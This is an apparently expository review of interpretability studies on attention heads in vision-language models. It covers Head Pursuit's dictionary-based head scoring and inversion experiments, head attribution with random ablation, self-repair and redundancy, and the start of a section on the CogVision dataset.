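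$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\lVert H - H_r \rVert^2}{\lVert H \rVert^2}$$

An invented example with three coordinates shows the steps. Let the vector for "red" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "blue" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector for "seven" be (0, 0, 1). Suppose a head writes (3, 1, 0) for one picture and (1, 3, 1) for another.

1. In the first round, "red" matches the two outputs with a total of 3 + 1 = 4, "blue" with 2.6 + 3 = 5.6 and "seven" with 0 + 1 = 1. The algorithm picks "blue", which explains 15.76 of the total squared length of 21, or 75 per cent.
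2. What remains is (1.44, −1.08, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 1). Now "red" matches with 2.24 and "seven" with 1, so the algorithm picks "red".
3. Refitting gives 2.25 × red + 1.25 × blue for the first picture and −1.25 × red + 3.75 × blue for the second. The weight of "blue" on the first picture falls from 2.6 to 1.25, because "red" now accounts for part of the output.

Only the 1 in the last coordinate is left. A dictionary of the two colours therefore explains 20/21 of the variance, or about 95 per cent, while a dictionary containing only "seven" explains about 5 per cent. This head would rank high for colour and low for number.

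The score does not depend on the signs of a head's outputs or on their overall size. A head that wrote exactly the opposite of these vectors, and so pushed colour words down, would also get 95 per cent. Halving both outputs would leave the score unchanged too, so a head that contributes very little can rank first.

Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens is equivalent to one round of matching pursuit on a single input. Using many inputs and several rounds gives more coherent lists of words. For head 14 in layer 25 of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, the first five words matching pursuit picks on a set of trivia questions are "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The words the logit lens most often ranks near the top for the same head include "Sunday" and "breakfast".

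Head Pursuit tested its scores on Mistral before turning to images. Inverting the output of the heads that scored highest for country names made accuracy fall faster on questions whose answer is a country than on other questions. Inverting heads chosen with the logit lens harmed both kinds equally. The paper also used one list of offensive words to choose heads, then counted different offensive words in the model's text. Inverting 32 of these heads cut the count to 56 per cent of normal on one set of prompts and 72 per cent on another, while inverting random heads didn't lower it. The selected heads evidently affect an area of meaning, not just the words on the list.

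### Six sets of pictures

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses a version of Mistral-7B as its language model. Basile and colleagues gave it six classification tasks, with images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), satellite and aerial scenes (EuroSAT and RESISC45), textures (DTD) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They asked the model which digit, scene, texture or sign each image showed and listed the permitted answers in the prompt.

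For each task, Head Pursuit scored the heads with a dictionary made from the class names, then multiplied the outputs of the top 8, 16 or 32 heads by −1. As a control, it did the same to ten random sets of heads. Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and included none of the selected heads, which is a stricter control than V-SEAM's. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of the intact model's, with medians for the random sets.

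| Task | 8 selected | 16 selected | 32 selected | 16 random | 32 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

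Inverting sixteen heads, about 1.6 per cent of the model's total, removes about three quarters of its accuracy on digits. Accuracy on textures is much less sensitive to inversion. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads are redundant for textures, but the result also fits a more widely distributed computation.

Head Pursuit measures the overlap between two lists of heads by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the top 16 heads, the two digit tasks have a similarity of 0.68, which means they share 13 heads. The satellite and aerial tasks share nine, and neither shares any with the digit tasks. Two random lists of this length would share 0.25 heads on average.

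The two digit tasks have the same ten class names and therefore the same dictionary, so the overlap between them is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems. Because only the pictures differ, it is still a useful test of reliability, and the ranking stays largely the same when the pictures change from handwriting to photographs of houses. V-SEAM has no test of this kind. The satellite and aerial tasks have different dictionaries, though their class names cover similar subjects, such as forests and rivers.

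Basile and colleagues also inverted the heads chosen for each task and tested the model on all the other tasks. Of the studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to removing one category's heads and testing the model on the other categories. The next table gives the results for 16 heads, again as fractions of intact accuracy. Each row is the task the model performed, and each column is the task used to choose the heads.

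| Tested on | MNIST heads | SVHN heads | EuroSAT heads | RESISC45 heads | DTD heads | GTSRB heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **0.28** | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.43 | **0.25** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| EuroSAT | 0.90 | 0.96 | **0.64** | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| RESISC45 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.86 | **0.82** | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| DTD | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.01 | **0.94** | 0.96 |
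| GTSRB | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | **0.01** |

Inverting the MNIST heads reduces accuracy on MNIST to 28 per cent of normal but leaves EuroSAT at 90 per cent, about where random heads leave it. Inverting the EuroSAT heads reduces EuroSAT to 64 per cent and doesn't affect either digit task. This double dissociation means the same heads can't be serving both kinds of picture equally. Inverting 16 texture heads reduces accuracy on textures less than inverting 16 satellite heads does, so there is no sign of a texture-specific group at this size. There is a sign of one with 32 heads, where inverting the texture heads reduces accuracy on textures to 58 per cent and inverting any of the other lists leaves it at 82 per cent or higher.

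### The trouble with traffic signs

Inverting digit heads reduces accuracy on traffic signs to about half. Basile and colleagues attribute this to the numbers on some signs and suggest that certain heads contribute to number recognition across domains. The results with only eight heads inverted are consistent with this. Inverting the heads chosen for MNIST and SVHN leaves accuracy on signs at 58 and 63 per cent, while inverting those chosen for EuroSAT and RESISC45 leaves it at 91 and 80 per cent.

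With 32 heads, the difference disappears. Performance on traffic signs falls to 43 and 16 per cent with the MNIST and SVHN heads, and to 27 and 17 per cent with the EuroSAT and RESISC45 heads. Satellite pictures have no obvious connection with numbers on road signs, so a more likely explanation is that the traffic-sign task is easy to disrupt. A quarter of the random sets of 32 heads also reduced performance on it to about half or less.

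The effect is also lopsided. Inverting the top 16 heads for traffic signs leaves the digit tasks at 94 and 97 per cent, even though four of those heads are also on each of the digit lists. If digits and signs depended on the same number heads, this inversion should harm digit recognition too. Some heads may well serve numbers in both settings, but the damage to signs is poor evidence for it.

### Taking words out of captions

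In the second experiment, Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B for one-sentence captions of everyday scenes from the Flickr30k photo collection. For each category (colours, sentiments and quantities), they used a list of words to choose heads, then either inverted the heads' output or multiplied it by 5. They counted how many words from the list appeared in the captions. To check that the captions were still good, they used CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches those written by people. All values in the table are relative to the intact model, which scores 1.

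| Category | Heads | Words when inverted | CIDEr when inverted | Words when amplified | CIDEr when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| Sentiments | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
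| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

Inverting eight heads removes nearly three quarters of the colour words and nine tenths of the sentiment words, with almost no loss in quality. Inverting random heads raises the median count slightly in most cases and never lowers it.

For quantity, intervening on the eight highest-ranked heads has little effect, but intervening on the next eight has a very large one, with or without the first eight. The same thing happens with digits in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B, where intervening on eight heads leaves MNIST at 97 per cent and 16 heads leaves it at 26. The score ignores how strongly a head writes, so a head whose output consists mostly of number words isn't necessarily one that the model depends on for numbers.

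Inverting the colour heads removes only the word "pink" from a caption about a dachshund in "a pink sweater". Without the quantity heads' normal output, "Two men holding a large check" becomes "Man holding a check". Amplifying the quantity heads gives "Two Two men" for the same picture, and turns a caption about two women walking dogs into one about three people walking two dogs. The repeated "Two" suggests that amplification makes the model more likely to produce number words rather than better at counting.

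The CIDEr scores show that the captions stay close to what people wrote, but not that only one category suffered. Testing that would require inverting the colour heads and counting number and sentiment words as well, and Basile and colleagues don't report such a test for captions. In their sentiment example, the caption loses the smile but keeps "long brown hair", which is encouraging but is only one picture.

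### Three more models

The researchers repeated both experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In most cases, inverting the selected heads again reduced classification accuracy far more than inverting random ones. The table gives the fraction of the intact model's accuracy that remains with 16 heads inverted, first for the selected heads and then for the median random set.

| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
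|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 / 1.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.12 / 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.01 |
| EuroSAT | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.75 |
| RESISC45 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 |
| DTD | 0.76 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.94 | 0.44 / 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.92 |

Results are most consistent across models for digits and vary a good deal for the other tasks. Intervening on 16 heads hardly affects texture accuracy in LLaVA-NeXT-7B but removes three quarters of it in Gemma. These replications test each task's heads only on that task. The cross-dataset test, the best evidence for selectivity, was run on only one model.

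The captioning results replicate well in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, where inverting 16 heads reduces colour words to 9 per cent of normal and sentiment words to 6 per cent, while CIDEr stays at 97 and 98 per cent respectively. The results are less consistent in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, inverting eight heads cuts colour words to 14 per cent, but inverting 16 leaves 42 per cent and inverting 32 leaves 44 per cent. Inverting random sets of 32 heads leaves 51 per cent, because inverting that many ruins the captions altogether. In Gemma, inverting 32 selected heads doesn't reduce colour words at all.

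Basile and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of heads in these two models. That can only be part of the reason, since both have about three quarters as many heads as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where inverting 32 heads still works as intended. The researchers also left out settings in which inverting the selected heads reduced CIDEr to half or less. For sentiments in Qwen, for instance, they report results only for eight heads. The claim that editing 1 per cent of heads can control a concept has the strongest support in the LLaVA models.

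### Specialised output or specialised reasoning?

A head can affect answers to colour questions by helping to work out what colour a shirt is, or by helping to turn a colour that other components have already identified into the word "blue". Head Pursuit chooses heads by their resemblance to output words and measures success by the words that the model produces, so it is well suited to finding the second kind. Any model that can describe colours needs components that make "blue" more likely than "seven" when the answer is a colour, so the informative result is that so few heads do so much of this work. These heads needn't also help to examine or compare what is in the image.

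With 32 heads inverted, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both score 0.00 on MNIST. A model that had only stopped recognising digits and was guessing among the ten would still be right about 10 per cent of the time. Either the two models no longer answer with a permitted digit, or they consistently avoid the correct one, which would mean that they still have information about what it is. Both possibilities suggest that the inversion interferes with the output.

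Inverting a head's output makes such interference likely. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "blue". Removing the head lowers that logit by 2, but inverting its output lowers it by 4 and sends later layers a signal against "blue" that the intact model wouldn't have produced. The damage can therefore be greater than the model's reliance on the head. The random heads are also inverted, but they are matched by layer and may have weaker outputs than the selected heads. Replacing each head's output with its average would avoid the problem, as would matching the random heads by output size.

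There is also some evidence that the selected heads do more than supply output vocabulary. The scores for pictures come from the image positions, which precede the question, so a head that writes something like "seven" there does so before the model has been asked for a digit. Some of these heads may therefore take part in recognition. The experiments can't confirm this, because the inversion applies at every position, including the last one, where the answer appears. Basile and colleagues propose disabling heads only at the image patches as future work.

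Head Pursuit lists three limitations of its approach. The method assumes that a head's output is a linear combination of word vectors, which may miss nonlinear structure. It also depends on the word list, and an incomplete or noisy list can favour the wrong heads. In Gemma, for example, the algorithm selected heads that write individual letters unless the sentiment list contained only single-token words. Finally, the intervention is deliberately crude, since it rescales or inverts a head's entire contribution.

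Head Pursuit's classification tasks use one question template but draw their answers from different vocabularies, whereas V-SEAM's categories differ in the wording of the questions. Changing the form of the answer would help to distinguish heads specialised for output from heads specialised for reasoning. After inverting the digit heads, a researcher could ask "Is this digit a seven?" or offer the ten digits as lettered options. If accuracy recovered, the heads mainly write digit words, but if it stayed low, they probably also help recognise digits. For colour, the researcher could ask whether the man's shirt and hat match, which requires the model to compare two colours but not to name either.

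## Head attribution: which heads carry an object's identity in ten models

V-SEAM scores each head by removing it alone, and Head Pursuit selects heads by their outputs. Either method can misjudge a head if other heads can take over its function. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead disabled hundreds of heads at a time in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They used a simpler task, naming the main object in a photograph, and tested ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL).

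Kim and colleagues used 200 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each had a single main object, which the model named correctly. They always asked the model "What is the main object in the image?" and told it to answer in one word. Because the wording is the same for every object, it can't explain why different heads matter for a dog and a boat, whereas differences in wording might explain such a result in V-SEAM.

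The ablation is also narrower than V-SEAM's. The researchers replace a head's keys (which help set the attention weights) and values (the content it passes on) with averages over 100 COCO images, but only at the image positions. The head can still read the text, so one that only helps to parse English shouldn't score as important here.

### No single head accounts for much

Kim and colleagues scaled the logit of the model's answer so that 0 is its value when no head can read the image and 1 is its value in the intact model. They then blocked one head at a time. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of this range.

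Some heads could still matter much more than others. An equal share for each of 1,024 heads would be about 0.1 per cent, so a head that accounted for 4 per cent would have forty times its share, and 25 such heads could account for the whole effect. It's also possible that a few heads contribute much more than 5 per cent, but that the rest of the model compensates when one is missing, which is called self-repair. Kim and colleagues think that many heads contribute and that self-repair hides part of each one's contribution.

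### How a model makes up for a missing part

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a text-only model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, according to the logit lens. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

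Later layers responded when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt. The heads in layer 20 contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. They define

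$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the prediction even improved when they removed a helpful head.

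Some of this repair happens without any response from other heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Repair also comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

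More recent work disagrees about whether anything switches on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They had four text models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal of the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. They called the strength of the signal λ, which is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

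$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components are counterweights, which oppose the signal more when it is strong and less when it is weak. A backup's output would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level, when the backup would switch on. But the components were chosen because they write words about truth and falsity, so the same pattern may not hold for heads that help to name objects.

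Both processes may occur in one model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they did so, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying stopped suppressing it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of text models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even with nothing removed.

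The distinction affects what a small ablation effect means. If a counterweight cancels most of a head's contribution, the head adds little to the intact model's answer. But if a backup takes over only after the head is removed, the head may account for most of that answer.

### Two heads that hide each other

Suppose two heads can each fetch the dog's identity from the picture, and either one is nearly enough for the answer "dog". On Kim and colleagues' scale, the logit might look like this:

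| Head A | Head B | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1.00 |
| Removed | Intact | 0.95 |
| Intact | Removed | 0.95 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.00 |

Removing either head alone lowers the score by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by the full 1.00, ten times the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who tested the heads only one at a time would miss this and conclude that neither matters much.

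*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early text model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the name to the output, giving it a margin of 2.57 logits over "John". Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

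Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on testing single components in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They instead remove the known heads first and look for others whose importance grows. In the two-head example, the effect of removing B rises from 0.05 to 0.95 once A is gone. On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. The method requires knowing the main heads already, and nobody knew them for object naming in vision-language models.

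### Removing three quarters of the heads

Head attribution, the method Kim and colleagues adapted from earlier work on other model components, doesn't need a starting set. For each picture, they run the model 10,000 times, each time blocking a different random 75 per cent of the heads from the image. They record which heads were intact as a list x of ones and zeros, together with the resulting logit π(x). They then fit a linear model to 80 per cent of the runs:

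$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

The coefficient θ_n estimates how much head n adds to the logit, averaged over many combinations of other heads. Processing one picture with LLaVA-1.5-7B takes about 0.8 hours on a single GPU, or roughly 160 hours for all 200.

The linear model predicts the remaining 20 per cent of the runs well. The next table shows how much of the variation in the logit the model explains and the correlation between predicted and actual logits, averaged over pictures.

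| Model | Explained variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.91 |

It would be easy to read these figures as evidence that each head makes its own separate contribution, but they are compatible with heavy redundancy. In the two-head example, if each head is missing in three quarters of the runs independently of the other, an ordinary linear fit gives both heads the coefficient

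$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.725$$

The method therefore finds both heads, which single ablation would miss. The fit explains 87 per cent of the variance, with a correlation of 0.93, even though the two heads are almost perfect substitutes. When both heads are intact, it overpredicts, giving 1.51 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on runs with the same proportion of heads blocked, so the good fit applies to models that have lost most of their access to the image. The coefficients show what a head can contribute when many others are blocked, which may be more than it contributes in the intact model.

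The share of heads removed also matters. If only 12.5 per cent were removed, the two coefficients in the example would fall to about 0.16, because each head's substitute would nearly always be present. Kim and colleagues tried removal rates from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent and found that rates above 50 per cent gave better rankings.

### Enough heads, and all of them

To check the rankings, Kim and colleagues block every head from the image, then restore heads in order of their coefficients. Faithfulness is the logit with only the chosen heads unblocked, π(x), and should approach 1. Completeness is the logit with only the chosen heads blocked, π(1 − x), and should approach 0, so lower is better. The researchers count how many heads it takes for faithfulness to exceed 0.8 and for completeness to fall below 0.2.

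In all ten models, head attribution needs fewer heads for both than choosing them at random, by their attention to the image, or by ablating one head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this also holds for stricter and looser thresholds.

Completeness requires far more heads than faithfulness. In the two-head example, restoring A alone brings the logit to 0.95, which is enough for faithfulness. But blocking A alone also leaves it at 0.95, so completeness requires blocking both heads. With ten interchangeable heads, completeness would require all ten, while one would still be enough for faithfulness.

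If the heads' contributions were additive, the logit from the chosen heads and the logit from all the others would sum to 1. Any set that reached 0.8 would leave 0.2 for the rest, and there would be no gap. The gap is better evidence about redundancy than the linear fit because it compares small sets of heads with nearly intact models.

The gap also tends to widen as models get larger. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads, probably because they are more complex. Some of the increase could be because larger models have more heads in total, since LLaVA-1.5-13B has about 1,600 and the 7B model has 1,024. The researchers count heads rather than proportions of heads, so the trend doesn't show how much more redundant a larger model is for its size.

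A gap could also arise without any head acting as a backup. Hundreds of heads could each add a little evidence for "dog", with the total levelling off once there is enough. Two fifths of the evidence might then bring the logit to 0.8, while nearly all the evidence would have to be removed to get the logit below 0.2. The rescaling of the residual stream that Rushing and Nanda describe could produce some levelling off of this kind. Evidence spread across hundreds of heads would be diffuse computation, whereas a few interchangeable heads would be a more concentrated form of redundancy.

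Kim and colleagues connect their results with attention head superposition, the idea that a model spreads one function over several heads, each holding a different part, to make the most of a limited number of parameters. Removing one of these heads should leave the result incomplete, whereas it should do little harm if the heads are redundant, meaning that each can perform the whole function. The large gap between faithfulness and completeness points to redundancy, but it doesn't exclude superposition, since a model could spread a function over several heads and also have spare copies of it.

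The amount of redundancy differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines cases where a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but in 85.5 per cent of those cases, removing any one head alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head, L15H7, accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect. Testing heads one at a time would therefore work much better in PaliGemma. Single removals that left the answer unchanged still shifted the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, which measuring accuracy alone would not detect.

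Training can also produce alternative routes. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained vision-language models to compare images better. When training could change any part of the model, the improvement relied partly on heads already known to matter for comparison, but other routes compensated when those heads were reset. The paper calls the heads a "convergent rather than an exclusive pathway", because training tends to lead to them without making the model depend on them alone.

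### Looking at the image is not the same as using it

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its attribution coefficient in any of the ten models. Many studies, including some that look for heads common to every kind of question, instead assume that a head matters if it attends strongly to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little to naming the object. Most of the important heads are in the middle and later layers.

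Even a high attention weight won't help the model name the dog if the patches a head attends to contain no information about it, or if the head's value matrix discards that information. Models also put large weights on a few uninformative positions, known as attention sinks.

The correlation may look weaker than it is because Kim and colleagues average each head's attention to the image over all of the roughly 20 text positions. Image information enters at only a few of these, so a head that attends to the image from only one of them could be essential and still have a low average. Kim and colleagues found the important positions by restricting the model to its most important heads and blocking the flow of image information to one text position at a time. The positions that mattered were the final colon and pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" before it, which marks where the model's reply begins.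 In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the flow to just three positions preserved 97.7 per cent of the logit. In the other models, keeping the flow to only the important positions preserved between 82 and 99 per cent.

The words of the question received almost no image information directly. Kim and colleagues infer that the meaning of the question first moves to the final positions, where certain heads retrieve the relevant information from the image. In the route imagined earlier for the blue shirt, one head instead brings the colour to the word "shirt" and another carries it to the end. However, "What is the main object?" doesn't name anything in the picture, so the model may treat a question about a shirt differently.

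Attention is a better guide to which parts of the image matter. Kim and colleagues applied the same attribution method to image patches in the LLaVA models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patch coefficients had a correlation of 0.70 with attention weights adjusted to give important heads and text positions more influence. Only some of the object's patches and a few background patches contributed to the answer.

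### Similar objects, similar heads

The evidence for category-dependent heads comes from comparing coefficients across pictures. Each picture has one coefficient per head. Kim and colleagues gathered up to 15 pictures for each object that LLaVA-1.5-7B named correctly at least ten times. They then plotted the pictures in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep pictures with similar coefficients close together.

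Pictures of the same object formed clusters, even though the object's size and position varied. Objects from the same COCO super-category, such as animals or vehicles, were also usually close together. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B showed similar patterns, so this result covers four of the ten models.

Such a map doesn't reliably show how far apart the clusters really are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any map with well-defined clusters could have come from data with strong or arbitrarily weak separation. The method can also absorb distant outliers into a cluster. Still, t-SNE never receives the object names, so if points with the same name keep landing together, the coefficients must contain some information about the object. To show how much, Kim and colleagues could have reported how often a picture's nearest neighbour in the original coefficients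 shows the same object, or how much more similar the coefficients of two dog pictures are, on average, than those of a dog picture and a boat picture.

They measured similarity across prompts by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B for the main object in nine other ways, with 40 samples per prompt, and comparing the coefficients with those from the original question. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, averaging 0.95, so the pattern evidently holds when the question is reworded. But if the same general-purpose heads matter for every picture, any two lists of coefficients will be similar. Without the similarity between the coefficients for dogs and boats under the same prompt, a value of 0.95 can't show that the object-specific part of the pattern is stable.

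LLaVA-1.5-7B also showed similar coefficients for the same kind of object across visual styles, in a test on 300 photographs, sketches and clip-art images from the DomainNet dataset. This helps to rule out the possibility that the original clusters formed because the heads respond to typical backgrounds, such as water around boats, since sketches and clip art often have little or no background. However, the evidence is again a t-SNE map, with no measure of how much the style changes the coefficients.

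A harder problem, which Head Pursuit shares, is that each object has its own answer, so a head may matter for dog pictures because it helps produce the word "dog", not because it helps recognise dogs. Related words such as "dog" and "cat" also tend to have similar vectors in a language model, so heads that supply output words could create the super-category clusters too. Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to the most important heads and found that many favour the answer or related words. This shows that the heads carry meaningful content, but it is consistent with both explanations.

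Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a similar map, also for LLaVA-1.5, in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took questions from two datasets, sorted them into four groups by meaning and ran the model on each question twice, once with a right answer attached and once with a wrong one. They then calculated the difference between the two runs in the heads' outputs at the last position. On a t-SNE map, the differences from the four groups occupied separate regions. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction separating true from false answers varies with the subject. They use a different correction for each group to reduce the model's false statements.

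Their map is weaker evidence about separate heads than Kim and colleagues' coefficients, which at least measure how much each head matters. Two groups of questions can differ on the map even if they use the same heads, because those heads can write different things. Some questions also ask for yes or no, while others offer several options. If the four groups contain different proportions of these, the map may partly separate "yes" and "no" from the names of options. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same question about every picture.

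### Shared heads and spare heads

Kim and colleagues grouped the heads by how their coefficients varied across pictures and found two main types. Some heads were important for nearly every picture, and others only for certain objects. Their published examples include the five heads with the largest coefficients for each of three pictures in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Heads that appear for more than one picture are in bold.

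| Picture | Five most important heads |
|---|---|
| Dog | L14H26, **L14H29**, **L15H22**, L16H4, **L20H5** |
| Boat | **L14H29**, L17H9, **L17H18**, L18H12, L20H12 |
| Doughnut | **L14H29**, **L15H22**, **L17H18**, L17H30, **L20H5** |

L14H29 is important for all three pictures. The dog and the doughnut share three heads, although one is an animal and the other is food. According to the logit lens, L20H5 favours "dog" for the dog and words such as "bread" and "cookies" for the doughnut. A general-purpose head that fetches the identity of whatever is in the picture would behave this way. L17H9, which favours "boat" and "floating", is among the important heads only for the boat, but three pictures are too few to show that it specialises in boats.

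Kim and colleagues suggest that the language model partly determines the role of each head. LLaVA-1.5 and the version of LLaVA-NeXT in this study use the same language model, and their important heads have similar distributions. (The version of LLaVA-NeXT in Head Pursuit uses Mistral.) The suggestion also fits V-SEAM's finding that InstructBLIP relies heavily on a few heads trained only on text.

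Kim and colleagues' results support both sides of the debate. The coefficients vary with the object, so the model doesn't use every head equally for every picture. However, a small set of important heads is usually sufficient but not necessary for naming the object, because many other heads can largely replace them. A model could have a large pool of heads for each object, with the pools partly overlapping.

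The study doesn't test whether blocking the heads for one category impairs the model's ability to name objects from another, which would show how separate these pools are. Blocking only the few heads that are enough to name a dog might have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that those heads play no part in naming dogs. Blocking the much larger set needed for completeness would stop the model from naming dogs, but that set might include so many general-purpose heads that the model could no longer name boats either. If blocking the larger dog set impaired only the naming of dogs, and blocking the larger boat set impaired only the naming of boats, this double dissociation would be much stronger evidence for separate groups of heads than any map of clusters.

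## CogVision: heads sorted by cognitive function instead of subject matter

Naming a dog and naming a boat are the same operation on different subject matter. A model could also divide its heads by operation, so that some read the picture, some recall facts and some do arithmetic, whatever the question is about. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for this division in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* and compare it to the regions of the human brain. This division also matters for the studies of semantic categories, because questions about different kinds of content often require different operations.

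### Questions split into steps

Jiang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from nine visual reasoning benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1 split each into subquestions and label each subquestion with one cognitive function. Human annotators discarded illogical splits and corrected wrong labels. A second model, o3, disagreed with about 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers, and an annotator settled these cases. The resulting dataset, CogVision, has 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions.

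In one example, the model sees a table from a medical study and has to find the odds ratio, which measures how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. CogVision labels each step with a cognitive function: reading four numbers from the table is high-level visual reception, recalling the formula is language knowledge recall, calculating 400 × 400 / (100 × 100) = 16 is math reasoning, and choosing option B is decision-making. The other four functions are low-level visual reception (such as recognising colour and shape), visual knowledge recall (such as knowing that a cat has a tail), extracting information from language, and inference.

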